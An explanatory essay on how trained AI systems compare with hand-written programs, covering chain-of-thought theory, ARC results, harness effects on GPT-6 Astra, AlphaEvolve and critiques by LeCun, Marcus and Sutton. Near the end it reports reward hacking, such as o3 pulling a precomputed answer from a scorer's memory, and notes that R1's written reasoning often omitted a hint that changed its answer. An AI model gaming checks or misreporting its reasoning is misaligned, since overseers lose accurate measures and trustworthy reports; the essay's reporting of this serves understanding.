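If five cups stand in a row and somebody repeatedly swaps two of them, a network could work out where each cup ends up by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. A network with a fixed number of layers can't complete enough rounds when the sequence of swaps is long enough, and nobody knows a method that avoids this. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those solvable by circuits of fixed depth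 and reasonable size whose gates can count. Most theorists believe that the cup problem is outside this class.

Now let the model write down the order of the cups after every swap. It can start with ABCDE, write BACDE after the first swap and BCADE after the next, and at each step it only has to look at the last order and the next swap. The written tokens serve as a memory, like the internal state of a recurrent network. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much this helps for an input of length n:

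| Number of written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, including the cup problem |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is itself a fixed power of n |

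*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer can imitate any program if there is no limit on the number of steps it takes. The proof shows how to set the parameters so that each token the transformer writes records one step of a simulated computer. It makes small changes to the standard architecture and idealises how a transformer selects information from earlier tokens. It shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

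R1-Zero's long answers are evidence that training can find useful procedures of this kind. In one answer the model may choose a method, carry it out, check the result and try another, and nobody wrote that sequence. A lookup table is a poor description of such a system. Even if every token came from something like a table, the whole answer would come from thousands of steps that depend on one another, just as a processor with a fixed table of instructions can run any program.

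The steps a model writes do not always accurately record how it reached its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. R1 mentioned the hint in only 39% of those cases.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet's ARC test, published in 2019, allows a fairly direct comparison of the two designs. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to mirror the picture and then recolour the largest shape.

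A hard-coded program by Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public contest in 2020. Wind wrote 142 functions that transform grids, and his program searched for a sequence of them that reproduced all the examples. There are about 407 million possible sequences of four functions, so the program needed shortcuts to search them. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. GPT-3, then the best-known language model, solved none. Wind's program could combine its functions in ways he had not foreseen, but it could solve only puzzles whose rules those functions could express.

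In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replaced the fixed list of functions with a language model. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, and a hand-written program ran them on the examples and kept the ones that worked. This method solved 50% of a public set of puzzles, while GPT-4o answering directly solved about 5% of a comparable set. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained by reward to write out long reasoning, scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the test in July 2026.

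The comparison favours training, but it isn't fully controlled. Developers could train their models on the public puzzles and on new ones in the same style, and OpenAI had used most of the public training set for o3. Wind also studied the public puzzles when choosing his functions.

### GPT-6 Astra and its harness

The test's third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. A player must find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two sets of scores for the same model because ARC Prize had tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the hand-written software around a trained model that manages its memory, tools and turns.

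The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets Astra keep only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long histories so that they fit in the context window. The table gives the scores for each setting of the model's reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
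|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores with the two harnesses differ by 37 points, and only the hand-written software differs between them, so training alone does not account for the 99.9%. But the adapter is very different from Wind's 142 hand-written functions. It contains no knowledge of the games and only keeps what the model has already worked out. With the Standard harness, Astra loses anything it leaves out of its notes and may have to work it out again. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved, which fits this explanation. So does the finding that extra reasoning usually raised scores with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter.

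With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the same software, so the harness does not explain the improvement over earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored with a different harness.

With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describing this as effectively human parity on the test. The foundation still declined to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them often lacks.

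### Trained models that write programs

In a separate test with a third harness, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize observed it building board parsers, search algorithms and planners for other games. Supporters of hand-writing had long recommended conventional programs like these, but here a trained model wrote them while playing.

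AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, turns this into a method of discovery. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. An evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system adds the promising ones to its collection.

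In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices, which are square tables of numbers, with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying it twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. For matrices with 1,024 rows, five rounds of this method need about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that frees about 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.

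The language model's parameters do not change while AlphaEvolve runs. AlphaEvolve selects programs by their scores, much as training selects a network's parameters by reward. The result is ordinary code that an engineer can read, test and edit, though nobody wrote it by hand. The approach works only where a computer can score the result, and people still have to write the scorer.

People are also using language models to help rewrite large pieces of everyday software. Jarred Sumner's July 2026 post "Rewriting Bun in Rust" describes moving Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust with the help of language models. A translation like this has an unusually clear target, because the old program already defines most of what the new one should do.

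### Learning rules that training discovers

The learning rule was the part of a reward-trained system that people had always written themselves. The DeepMind team whose learned rule outperformed MuZero's on the Atari games, led by Junhyuk Oh, turned the rule into a trained network as well. In Q-learning, Watkins had worked out the target towards which an agent moves its estimates. In the system of Oh and colleagues (2025), a second network with parameters η looks at a stretch of play and produces the targets. The agent, with parameters θ, moves its outputs towards them, and an outer loop changes the second network so that agents trained on its targets earn more reward:

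θ′ = θ − α · ∇θ D(target, output)

η ← η + β · ∇η J(θ′)

D measures the distance between the agent's outputs and the targets, and J is the reward the agent earns after the update. The outputs include predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify, so the outer loop also had to determine what to predict. Some of these predictions came to rise shortly before a reward or another important event. A rule learned on 57 Atari games also worked very well on another set of games that were not used to discover it, so its success was not limited to Atari.

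Training now produces one more layer that people used to write by hand. The layer above it, the outer loop, is a familiar kind of learning rule that people wrote.

### Systems learn what is scored

Reward training improves a model's score, which may not measure what its designers care about. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and a system trained against it for long enough tends to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training. It later used them to reward helpful and harmless answers, which no simple rule can check, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

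Models can also exploit hand-written checkers. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that o3, when asked to make a program faster, searched the computer's memory for the right answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. METR found such tricks in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, where the model could usually see exactly how METR would score it, and in less than 1% on another. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem in their small models by checking every step of the reasoning as well as the final answer, which was possible only because they had generated the tasks themselves and knew all the steps.

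Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that the time horizon depended on how it counted cheating and that it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model faces ten eight-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% (4 of 7) if the three tasks with cheating are left out. The time horizon is above eight hours by the first and third methods and below eight hours by the second. None of these methods is obviously correct, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

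### LeCun, Marcus and Sutton

Some of the best-known AI researchers still think language models are the wrong route to general intelligence, but they disagree about what is missing.

Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn how the physical world works, largely from video, and to plan with that knowledge. His preferred networks predict an abstract summary of what happens next and ignore details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. He already expected little from reward alone in 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction is the cake itself and reward is the cherry on top, because a reward carries so little information. R1-Zero fits that comparison quite well, since its reward training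 started from a model that had already learned by predicting text.

One of his older arguments has held up less well. He reasoned that if a language model goes wrong with probability e at each token, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)^n chance of still being correct. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% after 10,000. By this formula, R1-Zero should have become less accurate as its answers grew longer. But the formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected, and a model that writes "wait" and checks its work can sometimes correct them.

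Gary Marcus, who had argued against blank-slate learning in the debate about AlphaZero, disputed in September 2026 that Astra is a general intelligence. He has long advocated combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In a July 2025 essay he claimed that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally proved him right, since both did better when they could run conventional code. Astra's solvers and AlphaEvolve's programs are further examples of such combinations. He is right that the strongest systems use symbolic programs, which counts against the idea that a network alone is enough. But people did not have to write most of those programs or build in the knowledge they contain, which in 2018 he had considered a large part of what was necessary.

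Richard Sutton makes the opposite objection, that language models learn too little from reward and experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he complains that a language model's parameters never change once people start using it. He calls language models an amazing breakthrough but puts fluent language at 20% to 25% of intelligence. He thinks the world is so much more complex than any mind that an agent can only have a rough approximation of it, and must keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in.

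This is also why Sutton calls artificial training data "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes. Experts would have to understand the problem before they could make useful data for the drone, but it would not need experts if it learned from its own flights. When the interviewer brought up self-driving cars, many of which train largely in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator. He would let the agent learn and correct its own simulator.

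The main obstacle is that learning something new tends to damage what a network already knows, as Nguyen and colleagues saw when they trained models on hard problems. Sutton thinks this is entirely curable. His OaK architecture, described in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), learns a separate step size for every weight. If one weight has a step size of 0.1 and another 0.0001, the same error changes the first a thousand times as much, so knowledge that depends on the second survives. Another of his methods keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety that a network starts with.

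Astra is a problem for Sutton's claim that a system with fixed parameters no longer learns. It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them, usually in fewer actions than people needed, without any change to its parameters. But it kept what it learned in its notes and stored reasoning, so the next copy of Astra would have to start again unless someone gave it those records. Sutton also says that no system yet learns a model of the world and then plans with it. MuZero did that in 2019, though only one move at a time. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does it with abstractions it has discovered itself, is easier to defend.

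Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such an agent. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that Sutton thinks current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs fundamentally new ideas. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than language models at first. He may be right, but early failure would not show whether the methods will eventually work.
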